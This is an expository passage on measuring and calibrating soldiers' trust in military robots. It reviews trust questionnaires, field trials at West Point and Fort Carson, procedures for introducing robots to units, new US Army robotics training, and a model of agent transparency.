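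A single rate can also hide poor resolution. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time in daylight and 65 per cent in smoke, a soldier who expects 80 per cent in both looks calibrated over an equal mix of the two, but trusts the robot too little in daylight and too much in smoke.

The robot also makes few errors, so estimates of over-reliance are imprecise. With only 20 wrong recommendations, Soldier A's measured over-reliance of 70 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 85 per cent, and Soldier B's with one between 58 and 92 per cent. A trial of this size is therefore too small to distinguish the two soldiers' over-reliance. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would make only about five errors in 100 recommendations, which would provide even less evidence.

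### What questionnaires detect

Researchers have mostly measured trust by asking people about it. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability among the weaknesses of this method, meaning the wish to give an answer that looks good. For example, a soldier who knows that the company commander likes the robot has a reason to report more trust in it than they feel.

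The most common trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). They had people rate how closely various words were related to trust or distrust, concluded that trust and distrust were opposites, and wrote 12 statements for people to rate from one to seven. Five statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and most of the other seven express trust. The standard score adds up all 12 ratings after reversing those for the distrust statements.

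That total probably mixes two attitudes. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed forms from 91 people in six Army experiments. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, produced one group for trust and another for distrust. In one experiment with 20 people, trust scores correlated with how reliable people thought the software was in all four test conditions, while distrust scores did so in only one. It therefore seems better to report the two scores separately. Wright and colleagues also discarded 101 of the original 604 forms because they were filled in by stand-ins, incomplete, contradictory, finished implausibly fast or had the same answer for every item. Tired soldiers in a field trial are unlikely to fill in the forms more carefully.

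On Schaefer's 2016 Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which is specific to robots, respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do things such as function successfully or meet the needs of the mission. These percentages are easier to compare with the robot's record than a rating of 5.5, but they don't show whether a soldier can tell which of the robot's outputs are wrong. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has only nine statements, some about how well people understand the system and others about how well it performs. The answers about understanding can help a trainer, because a soldier may rate a robot highly without knowing what it is supposed to do.

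A questionnaire is useful for calibration only if its scores change when the robot gets better or worse. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses this problem, starting from the concern that surveys written for human teams or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to a team with an autonomous member. The proceedings also printed a corrigendum (2025), which anyone choosing a questionnaire based on the paper's comparison should check. Home-made questionnaires and single questions usually lack quality checks and make studies hard to compare (Scharowski, 2025), so writing a new questionnaire for each trial does not solve the problem.

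### When trust scores and behaviour disagree

Even a well-made questionnaire may fail to predict what people do. In a US Army experiment, 17 military aviators each completed four five-minute trials, managing four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that neither trust scores on the Jian questionnaire nor scores on a separate questionnaire about the aviators' general tendency to trust automation predicted how long they left the automation on.

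The task mattered much more. The aviators handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. An observer who took every acceptance as a sign of trust would therefore have mistaken the effect of workload for trust.

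The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have been good enough to be worth using, and people did score higher the more they used the automation, so equal use may not indicate poor calibration. The experiment measured reliance as the time the automation was on, which doesn't separate moments when it was right from moments when it was wrong. Measuring behaviour alone can therefore leave the same gap as a questionnaire. With 17 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest link between trust and use, and using the combined Jian total may have obscured such a link.

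In a search-and-rescue experiment, however, Hartzler, a research scientist at the training company CAE USA, used a new measure that asked people about their trust while they worked. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when people reported high trust. This result may differ from the earlier one because a rating at the end of a trial has to summarise several minutes in which trust may have gone up and down. Both results support asking people about their trust briefly and often, and checking their answers against what they did.

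### Speech, heart rate and unconscious associations

Stopping soldiers to ask questions disrupts a mission, so researchers have looked for signs of trust that they can record continuously. In a simulation for the Army's Wingman project, pairs of West Point cadets directed an armed robotic vehicle on a virtual gunnery range. One cadet controlled its movement and the other its weapon, under a veteran commander. A wrist monitor recorded heart rate and the skin's electrical response, according to the U.S. Army, and the team also collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, and audio and video. Milner, Seong and colleagues (2020) conclude only that performance, behaviour and physiology "may provide useful windows" into trust (*Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics*).

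Gunnery scores are the weakest of these indicators, because a skilled crew can do well with a robot it distrusts. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that crews at live exercises at Fort Carson in 2020 often qualified at gunnery while giving low to moderate trust ratings.

*Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger search for indicators, which compared about 300 physiological and behavioural variables with soldiers' questionnaire answers. Over two weeks, seven soldiers ran 17 scenarios in a simulator with one crewed vehicle and two robotic combat vehicles, with and without aids such as voice commands and ready-made formations. Soldiers used fewer adjectives when they trusted the automation more, perhaps because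 they relied on the shared display instead of verbal descriptions. The adjective count excluded "red", which was part of the vehicles' call signs. Soldiers who trusted their human teammates more talked more, but in a more negative tone, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The correlations between speech measures and trust were about 0.2, so each measure accounted for only around 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in trust. If researchers test 300 variables unrelated to trust once each at the usual threshold, about 15 will look significant by chance. The study was openly exploratory, and its results are worth testing in a new experiment, but they don't justify judging a platoon's trust by the adjectives its soldiers use.

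Ranes and colleagues left physiological signals out of their analysis of trust because the suitable ones measure arousal, which is closer to stress. A soldier's heart may race because the robot is behaving oddly, because someone is shooting, or because the soldier has just climbed stairs. Eye tracking may be more useful because it can show whether an operator looked at the video before accepting the robot's label. But it only records checking, and an operator can look at a wrong label and still believe it.

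Another approach tries to detect attitudes that people don't report. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) describes an implicit association test with 113 undergraduates with an average age under 19. They sorted pleasant and unpleasant words together with pictures of two Army scout robots, a tracked vehicle and the dog-like Spot. They took an average of 877 milliseconds when Spot shared a key with pleasant words, and 939 when the tracked vehicle did. This suggests a mild preference for Spot, but the test results did not correlate with the students' answers to two questionnaires about robots.

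The questionnaires covered robots in general, while the test compared one robot with another. A student who likes all robots equally would score high on the questionnaires and show no preference on the test. The difference in what they measured could explain why the results didn't correlate, although the researchers take the lack of correlation as a sign that self-reports miss something. They also acknowledge that the preference may have come from a liking for dogs. Nobody in the study used a robot or saw one fail, so the result is not evidence about whether trust matches ability. It does suggest that soldiers may start with different feelings about two machines that perform equally well.

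### The Armaments Center's soldier trials

The largest American effort to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots began in 2023, when the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. It assigned the Army's Armaments Center to develop measures for weapons that use AI. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report data from 114 soldiers at six events: 13 in a table-top war game, 10 at a drone demonstration, 26 in a virtual environment, 18 in exercises against a live opponent, 23 at an event where engineers connected new equipment, and 24 at a live firing.

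The researchers recreated operator and machine mistakes from the war game and live exercises in the virtual environment, so that later soldiers could face realistic failures under controlled conditions. They also spent a month with soldiers in the field, where commanders and operators wore audio recorders and operators also wore body cameras. Eleven members of one platoon filled in questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, after platoon missions and after company missions. Unlike a single survey at the end of an exercise, these repeated questionnaires can show when trust changed.

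Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own survey because the existing scales came mostly from civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. An experienced major and sergeant at West Point advised them. They asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks where mistakes can kill people, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The survey included ratings from one to five, true-or-false questions and short-answer questions.

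The questionnaire did not behave as a measure of trust should. Factor analysis of answers from three of the events sorted the questions into four groups. The first three concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was hard to interpret because its questions expressed trust but counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once. The three events had only 67 soldiers in total, which is few for such an analysis, so even the groups that made sense might change with more data. The comparison with a battle buddy is also ambiguous, because a low score may mean either that the soldier distrusts the robot or that the soldier has an excellent buddy.

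The live firing came closest to a direct test of calibration. The researchers planned to divide 18 soldiers into three groups that would use drones to drop training rounds on targets, with a different level of success for each group. They could then have checked whether trust followed performance. But the drones proved fragile, and the trial ended when all three were broken. Six other soldiers worked with an armed four-legged robot, which malfunctioned, and only four of them aligned its weapon and finished a practice round. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone breakdown an important data point on trust, but they report no trust scores from before and after it.

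The programme has also produced opinion surveys and guidance. Mezzacappa's earlier briefing describes a questionnaire in which 22 soldiers stated how much confidence, as a percentage, an AI would have to report before they acted on it. The target was a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle. Ten more soldiers answered a pilot version that varied the rules for opening fire. The answers would be most useful if compared with soldiers' behaviour, since a soldier who asks for 90 per cent in a classroom may act on 60 per cent under fire. The Pentagon's centre also published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, which covers operators' trust, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). No comparison of soldiers' trust with the weapons' performance seems to have followed.

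A newer study from outside the programme does address both kinds of error, over-reliance on AI and premature distrust of it. Researchers from Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and West Point compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public on both. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets could learn to be more appropriately sceptical of an AI's output while staying broadly optimistic about its potential. A survey of general optimism could therefore miss the change that training is meant to produce. The study concerned AI tools, not robots in the field.

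### A measurement plan for a field trial

The following plan would let a unit with limited time and few robots test calibration. It combines methods from these studies, but nobody has validated the combination.

| When | Ask the soldiers | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How often they expect the robot to be right at each task by day, at night and in smoke; their experience with robots | The robot's success rate at the same tasks and in the same conditions |
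| After training | The same estimates, plus a full questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores | Which of a set of recorded robot outputs they accept, including wrong ones |
| During missions | Up to three questions on trust and one on workload, at natural pauses | Each output, the soldier's response and its timing, any check the soldier made, and whether the output was right |
| After a failure | What they think went wrong and which functions they would still use, before anyone explains the fault | Their next decisions about the function that failed and about the others |

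The robot's success rate takes the most work to establish, and without it the other columns are of little use for judging calibration. Engineers can measure it before the soldiers arrive. During missions, someone must also check whether each output was right. For example, if the robot labels a landing empty, an exercise umpire has to know whether anyone was on it.

The recorded outputs solve part of the problem of scarce errors. If the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, showing each soldier 200 ten-second clips takes about 33 minutes and includes 20 errors. Adding errors would shorten the test, but it would lead soldiers to think the robot is less reliable than it is. During missions, each soldier may encounter only a handful of errors. Five are too few to judge any one soldier, but if 18 soldiers each encounter five, the unit can estimate its overall rate of over-reliance from 90 errors.

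Questions asked during missions have to be short, so a three-item version of the Jian questionnaire is more practical at a halt than the full 12 items. Observers should also note whether the soldier had a real choice about relying on the robot, since forced reliance is not evidence of trust. The workload rating also helps interpret reliance, since the aviators followed more prompts when they were busier.

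A trial with three drones should include a plan for losing all three. The researchers can ask the post-failure questions immediately, move the remaining missions to a simulator and ask again once the drones are repaired. They should then check whether soldiers have lost trust only in the part that failed. If a camera mislabels a doorway, soldiers have good reason to check its labels more often. If they also start steering by hand along roads where the robot has driven without trouble, the failure has made them rely too little on its driving, and the next training session should cover what the camera fault does and doesn't affect.

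## Introducing a robot to a unit

Soldiers have opinions about a robot before they work with it. They may have heard that another company's robot kept breaking down, or expect it to perform like robots in films. Whoever introduces the robot has to replace those expectations with accurate knowledge of what it can and cannot do, ideally before anyone's safety depends on the robot.

### What soldiers expect beforehand

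In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team with "potentially lethal robots". Their study, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described four robots to them, each more independent than the last.

| The robot | The cadets' answers |
|---|---|
| A human operator controls every function | About 94% willing or somewhat willing |
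| A human controls it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions alone | About 87% willing or somewhat willing |
| It decides how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing |
| It sets and completes its own tasks anywhere, without human input | 41.9% (Navy) to 50% (Air Force) unwilling or somewhat unwilling |

Weighted by the size of each service, about 47 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would refuse, and Government Executive's *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* repeated the phrase, but there is a majority only if respondents who were unsure are included.

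Willingness fell sharply once the robot began to make decisions about force. A cadet who objects to the third robot may be happy to walk behind an unarmed load carrier, so a commander shouldn't read these answers as reluctance to work with robots in general. But doubts about armed robots are strongest among the people most likely to lead mixed ground units. Of the 365 Army cadets, 189 were unwilling, somewhat unwilling or unsure about deploying with the third robot.

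The cadets cared most about whether the machine was safe and accurate. Eighty-three per cent rated safety an important risk and over 86 per cent said the same of accurate targeting and identification, compared with 45.4 per cent for the effect on unit cohesion. Only 26.5 per cent considered lower cost an important benefit, so a briefing that begins with how much money the robot saves the Army will probably not persuade them.

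*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that young soldiers will trust AI readily. It distinguishes "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, from "minotaur" teams, in which AI directs people. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the results in a podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" to about the same degree as they now trust systems for strategic decisions. If training can raise cadets' trust in machines that direct them, it can presumably also raise it too far.

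Senior officers are not necessarily more enthusiastic. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that officers questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. According to the version published by the Modern War Institute, he varied nine attributes of the technology to separate their effects. In the podcast, he added that senior officers had learned to support systems they do not trust. A colonel's praise for a new robot may therefore be weak evidence that the colonel trusts it.

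### What makes people trust a robot

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined results from earlier studies to compare how the robot, the person, and the environment (including the team and the task) influence trust. Ten studies reported correlations with trust, and eleven reported differences between experimental groups.

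| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Average difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance | .34 (5 studies) | .71 (2 studies) |
| Its other attributes, such as appearance and personality | .03 (5 studies) | .47 (8 studies) |
| The environment | .11 (4 studies) | .47 (5 studies) |
| The person | .09 (7 studies) | −.02 (2 studies) |

The last column gives the difference in average trust between two groups, measured in standard deviations (d). When d is .71, the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about 76 per cent of the people in the other group do. Performance has the largest figure in both columns, which is good news for trainers because it means people's trust depends at least partly on what the robot does.

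The ranking is less certain than it looks. The .71 comes from only two studies, although their results were close. The two experiments on characteristics of the person found differences of +.01 and −.88, so their average is not informative. Hancock and colleagues warn that they found too few studies to judge the effects of training or prior experience, which a unit can change. Almost all the studies measured trust only once, by asking people after they had interacted with the robot.

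*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update, kept the three categories and found significant influences in each, including the human one. The near-zero results for people in 2011 therefore probably reflected a shortage of evidence. The claim that performance matters most comes from the 2011 figures and is likely but not settled.

Soldiers may also hear about a robot before it reaches their unit. Hancock and colleagues describe a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. By contrast, soldiers in Iraq never used SWORD, a fully operational armed robot, in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not think it was safe. Soldiers have left other robots in their boxes because the robots had a bad reputation or looked too complicated.

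### The West Point robot study

Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira's article for the Modern War Institute gives the most detailed account of soldiers meeting a robot for the first time, during a summer exercise at the US Military Academy. The exercise involved 357 cadets, 97 per cent of them aged 19 to 21 and 73 per cent male. About three quarters had never used a robot in military training, and fewer than 1 per cent had a lot of experience. The cadets trusted one another highly. Most thought they could work with a robot to complete a task, but they tended to see robots more as tools than as teammates.

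The robot was Spot, a bright yellow four-legged machine with an all-round camera. It can navigate between waypoints on its own, but the researchers wanted it to behave consistently in an exercise that counted towards the cadets' grades, so they ran a Wizard of Oz study. Cadets gave spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree or show them what was behind a vehicle, and a researcher steered Spot as if it were obeying by itself. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain Spot's features, and they deliberately gave little advice on how to use it. Each platoon could use Spot or ignore it.

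#### Two missions with opposite outcomes

The platoons that carried out a raid, a quick strike on a group of buildings, were sceptical of the robot, Spot, at first. Cadets rolled their eyes at it, and one platoon leader asked sarcastically what it could do. Some platoons abandoned it and others kept it as a backup, but many eventually sent it ahead to scout the buildings, climb stairs and check rooms while the cadets stayed in safer positions. In one case it walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Most cadets who came to rely on Spot did so only near the end of the exercise, and others never gave it an order.

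Other platoons had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long hike through dense woods. Some of these cadets were excited about Spot at first, and one compared it to the Terminator. They soon found that it struggled with the terrain, moved more slowly than they did, and was so loud it gave away their position. They lost interest and stopped using it.

The cadets' first impressions were therefore a poor predictor of whether they would rely on the robot. Sceptics on the raid came to rely on it, while enthusiasts on the attack gave up on it. The simplest explanation is that Spot was useful around buildings but a burden in thick woods, which fits the meta-analytic finding on performance. Abandoning a noisy, slow robot on an approach march looks like calibrated trust, and a trainer who tried to increase the attack platoons' trust would have made them worse at their jobs.

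The study cannot prove this explanation because the two missions differed in more than terrain. On the raid, Spot was ready near the objective when the cadets arrived, so they had less time to get annoyed with it on the way. Segars and Rovira do not count how many platoons used or abandoned the robot, or compare mission results with and without it. Their evidence is mainly observations and quotations, which can help explain why soldiers keep or reject a robot but cannot show how often they do.

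Because a hidden operator was steering Spot, the raid platoons were learning to trust that person's judgement as well as the robot's legs and camera. Similarly, if the manufacturer's best operator runs a unit's first demonstration, the soldiers may expect the robot to perform as well when a private with two days' training takes over the controller.

#### Likeability and the operator

In questionnaires from the same project, 55 cadets rated the robot on five qualities and estimated how far they trusted it. Trust correlated with how likeable they found the robot (.50), how intelligent it seemed (.36) and how safe they felt around it (.32). It did not correlate significantly with human-likeness (−.08) or with animacy, which is how much the robot resembles a living creature (.12). The abstract of the published analysis lists animacy among the qualities linked to trust, but the results contradict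 this.

With 55 people, these correlations are imprecise. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .27 to .68 for likeability and from −.15 to .37 for animacy, so it is too early to say that a lifelike robot makes no difference to trust. The cadets on the questionnaire team's list also came from squads that had been given the robot, so platoons that left it on standby contributed little to the results.

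Trying to make robots more likeable in response would be a mistake. Cadets may have liked Spot because it had just done something useful, in which case likeability is a result of good performance. If a friendly name and a coat of paint did raise trust, the robot would be no better and the unit would be closer to relying on it too much.

*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), from the same project, found that cadets who trusted Spot's operator more also viewed the robot more positively, trusted and relied on it more, and were more willing to use it in future exercises. Since cadets were asked about the operator, at least some of them seem to have known that someone was steering Spot, which makes it harder to say how far they treated it as autonomous. Causation may also run in either direction, since cadets impressed by Spot would probably think well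 of its operator.

Soldiers can reasonably trust a robot because they trust its operator, as long as the operator steers it and watches its video. When software takes over either job, that reason no longer applies, but the soldiers may still trust the robot because it is "Sergeant Lee's robot."

### The Fort Carson experiment

The West Point cadets had a few minutes' introduction and one mission. Soldiers who tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 had much more preparation and still did not trust the machines. Eight soldiers trained as operators or gunners of the robotic vehicles, first in simulation and then on the real ones, which they controlled from inside two modified armoured vehicles. Four others ran the control vehicles.

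Four robotic vehicle crews took part in live-fire gunnery. Brewer and colleagues list seven scored engagements, each worth up to 100 points, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews totalled 600, 684 and 685. (The 684 is probably a misprint, because that crew's separate scores add up to 689.) The fourth crew, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

Yet the operators rated the robotic vehicles an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness on a scale from one to seven (SD = 1.13), and 1.43 for autonomous capability. Gunners rated them 3.50 for trustworthiness (SD = 1.38) and 2.00 for autonomous capability. The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, despite what Brewer and colleagues call substantial training.

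These averages come from very few people. Brewer and colleagues do not report how many soldiers gave each rating, but the operators' average and spread fit seven answers: five at the bottom of the scale, one 2 and one 4. The gunners' figures fit six. Thirteen answers from eight soldiers would mean some answered more than once, perhaps after changing roles. The operators clearly felt strong distrust, but one platoon's opinion of an early prototype cannot show how soldiers in general will view robotic vehicles.

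#### Under-reliance or sound judgement

The soldiers had good reasons for caution. The vehicles had technical faults, the displays had problems, and for safety the vehicles had to limit their speed when driving themselves. In after-action reviews, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability, and Brewer and colleagues think a lack of explanation when systems failed may have made matters worse. Driving by hand was probably the better choice under those conditions, and three crews still shot well while doing it.

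The researchers do not report how well the vehicles drove themselves or when soldiers took over from a vehicle that was doing fine, and they would have needed both to demonstrate under-reliance.

The gunners considered the self-driving a problem although they had not used it, which points to distrust that did not come from experience. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. The gunners could have been right, since an operator sitting in the same vehicle is a well-informed source. But they would have had no way of noticing if a later software update fixed the problem, and an opinion that spreads through a crew this way may persist long after the fault is gone.

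The operators' low ratings seem to be a sound judgement of an immature vehicle that needed improvement. The gunners seem to have based their ratings of the self-driving on other people's opinions, so their training needed to include watching the vehicle drive itself.

### A procedure for introducing a robot

The procedure below combines lessons from these studies with recommendations from trainers and researchers. The evidence for its parts varies and is strongest for choosing a first task that suits the robot. None of the studies compares complete ways of introducing a robot.

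#### Briefing

Segars and Rovira report that many West Point cadets felt overloaded with information as they got to know the robot Spot under the stress of the exercise. It would be better to brief soldiers at least a day before they need the robot. The briefing should cover what the cadets had to find out for themselves, such as how noisy the robot is, how fast it crosses rough ground, and which orders it can follow. It should also explain which functions a person controls and which the software performs, and introduce soldiers to the operator.

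The platoon leader should use the robot before the platoon does. Galliott and Wyatt argue that soldiers are unlikely to trust a robot their lieutenant is unwilling to deploy with, and that soldiers who distrust it will ignore it or leave it behind. Their survey of cadets did not test this, but the spread of opinion within the Fort Carson crews is consistent with it. The West Point researchers did not vary the timing or content of the briefing, so these are also matters of judgement.

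#### Practice with failures

Soldiers should next see the robot fail in training, when nothing depends on its success. With a four-legged robot that checks stairwells, a trainer could put someone in a corner that the camera misses, cut the radio link halfway up the stairs, and then repeat the search in smoke. Before each trial, the soldiers write down what they think the robot will do. The trainer can see from these predictions who expects too much of the robot and who expects too little. Afterwards, the trainer explains what went wrong and whether it is likely to happen again.

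The evidence for this step is indirect. At Fort Carson, unexplained faults seem to have contributed to distrust. Hancock and colleagues suggest that training can narrow the gap between what people think a robot can do and what it can actually do, but they had too little data to measure the effect. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public, described in the previous section, found that cadets could learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI tools. That is encouraging, but it is easier to reject a doubtful output on a screen than with a squad waiting.

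Maj. Daniel Yurkovich of the US Marine Corps proposed a more ambitious kind of practice, in which Marines would train the robot themselves. Each Marine would receive a removable AI unit with basic infantry skills, teach it in a game-like simulation, and plug it into the real robot for exercises and operations. Marines would learn the robot's habits by helping to form them. Government Executive reported that his experiment on the idea was inconclusive. One drawback of the idea is that a Marine who replaced a wounded operator would inherit a robot that someone else had trained.

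Galliott and Wyatt recommend that units without robots use war games or tabletop exercises. Leaders can learn where a robot fits into a plan this way, but the exercises don't expose soldiers to its noise.

#### A first task that suits the robot

The first mission should be one that the robot does well and that the soldiers can complete without it. For Spot, this would mean scouting a building from a short distance away rather than accompanying a platoon through thick woods. The contrast between the raid and the attack supports this choice, as does the meta-analysis, because people tend to trust a robot more when they see it perform well.

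But a well-chosen first task can also mislead soldiers. If they have only seen the robot succeed in daylight, they may trust it just as much at night. The second task should therefore include a condition in which the robot does noticeably worse, and the leader should tell the soldiers so beforehand. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* recommends introducing AI in phases, with training that covers both the human and the machine side of the team. A unit could set a test for each phase, such as searching 20 landings by day before trying any at night.

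A robot that gets all 20 landings right in such a test could still have a true error rate as high as about 14 per cent in those conditions. Soldiers who have just watched 20 successes will find that hard to believe, so the leader should keep the earlier failures in the discussion.

#### After-action review

After an exercise, US Army units hold an after-action review, a discussion of what they planned, what happened and why. Reviews at Fort Carson revealed the novice crew's problem with targets and the soldiers' reasons for distrusting the vehicles. Brewer and colleagues want future reviews to include the robotic vehicles and measures of how the team worked, using software designed for crews with both crewed and uncrewed vehicles. They do not report whether the 2020 reviews changed anyone's later trust or reliance, so the evidence supports using reviews to find problems but not yet to correct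 trust.

A useful review would compare the robot's recorded video and commands with the soldiers' memories. Suppose a squad says that the robot "missed" a man on the landing. The recording may show that the camera never pointed at him, that he was visible but the operator overlooked him, or that the software mislabeled him. Only the last is a reason to distrust the software, so a squad that blames the robot in all three cases will learn the wrong lesson for its next mission.

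The leader should collect opinions in writing before the discussion, so that one confident operator doesn't sway the others. Soldiers who left the robot behind should answer too, since their reasons may reveal a defect, a bad briefing, or a mission that didn't need a robot. If a failure has damaged trust that the robot still deserves, the unit can use the repair methods in "Responding to robot errors and preventing over-reliance".

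### The Army's new courses and technicians

In 2026 the US Army began training people who could run such introductions. The three-week pilot course at Fort Benning is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for sergeants first class and above. In the first week, according to the U.S. Army, students study types of autonomous system and ground vehicles, then plan an operation as a company commander against an instructor who plays an adaptive enemy. The second week covers small drones, the use of radio frequencies, and the effects of terrain and weather, and ends with a defensive exercise. In the third week, students discuss leadership and ethics and plan an attack with robots.

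The course teaches leaders what several kinds of robot can and cannot do, which they need to know for a briefing. But its main exercises are about planning, and most squad leaders rank too low to attend. A platoon sergeant who has taken it will still have to arrange practice with the platoon's own robot.

The Army has also created a specialist job, the robotics technician. The first ten graduated on 2 October 2026 after a 19-week course at Fort Bragg. All are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers. They learned to write code, operate robots, counter enemy robots, and build systems that navigate without satellite or radio signals (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). For their final task, they designed, printed and programmed a robot in field conditions.

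The main job of the Army's new robotics technicians is to advise commanders. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the programme, said that the Army had noticed a gap, from brigade level upwards, in understanding how to integrate robots into operations (Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Commercial products change quickly, so advisers have to keep learning, as Tucker (2026) stresses in *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*. A separate robotics course for special operations troops had graduated its first class in May, according to Wasickanin (2026), in *Forging Overmatch*.

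The technicians serve in special operations units for now, but the Army plans to place them more widely. Slayton reported that on 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered posts for them, and for a new class of drone specialists, in "all applicable Army units". Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that by August the Army was already training about 30 of the drone specialists a week at a base in Arizona. At that rate it would produce roughly 1,500 a year.

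Ordinary soldiers are getting some of this training too. In October, officials from the 2nd Cavalry Regiment described flying drones, countering enemy drones and using ground robots as "new basics" (Stassis (2026), in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*). Another Modern War Institute article argues that training has to move beyond flying, because soldiers will increasingly supervise autonomous systems and check AI recommendations. A good drone pilot may have had little practice in noticing that the software has labelled a tractor as a tank.

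The early accounts of these programmes give the number of graduates and the subjects taught, but do not measure whether units rely on robots more appropriately afterwards. Ten technicians advising at brigade level also cannot introduce every robot to every platoon, but they could record each model's failures across the brigade and pass the record to the platoon sergeants who give the briefings. If a model lost its radio link in a concrete stairwell in September, a platoon that received that model as its first robot in November would know about the failure and could practise for it before sending the robot into a similar stairwell.

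## Showing soldiers what the robot intends and why

Soldiers can learn from a briefing what a robot is able to do. During the mission they also need to know what it is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next, especially when it does something nobody ordered. Suppose a robot carrying a squad's water and batteries leaves the agreed track and turns towards a dry stream bed. The soldiers walking behind it can't tell from its movement whether it has found a way around a fallen tree or its software has mistaken a shadow for one.

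Transparency is how well an interface lets a person understand a robot's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of transparency, called SAT, that has guided a series of US Army experiments. The model lists what an interface should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

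### The three levels of the SAT model

At level 1, the interface shows the robot's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasons for those actions, including constraints such as impassable ground or a low battery. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

| SAT level | Display |
|---|---|
| 1: current actions and plans | Leaving planned track. Turning right along stream bed. Destination unchanged: rally point. |
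| 2: reasoning | Fallen tree blocks planned track. Arriving on time has priority over saving battery. |
| 3: projected outcome | Arrival at 14:20. Battery on arrival: 35 per cent. |
| 3: uncertainty | Stream bed may be soft. If so, arrival could be as late as 14:40. |

Level 1 alone shows the operator that the turn is deliberate, but doesn't help the operator decide whether to stop the robot. A soldier who has just walked down the track and seen no tree can tell from the level 2 line that the robot is mistaken. The same line shows a squad leader who would rather the robot arrive late than with a flat battery that it is following a priority the leader never set. The level 3 lines matter most to the person planning the next step at the rally point, because 14:40 may be too late.

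The SAT levels don't have to build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a 2017 review for Australia's defence science organisation, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this.

The model also doesn't predict that more transparency will produce more trust, since trust should fall if a display reveals that a robot is unreliable. Yet in several of the experiments, researchers counted a rise in trust as a success without checking whether the robot deserved it.

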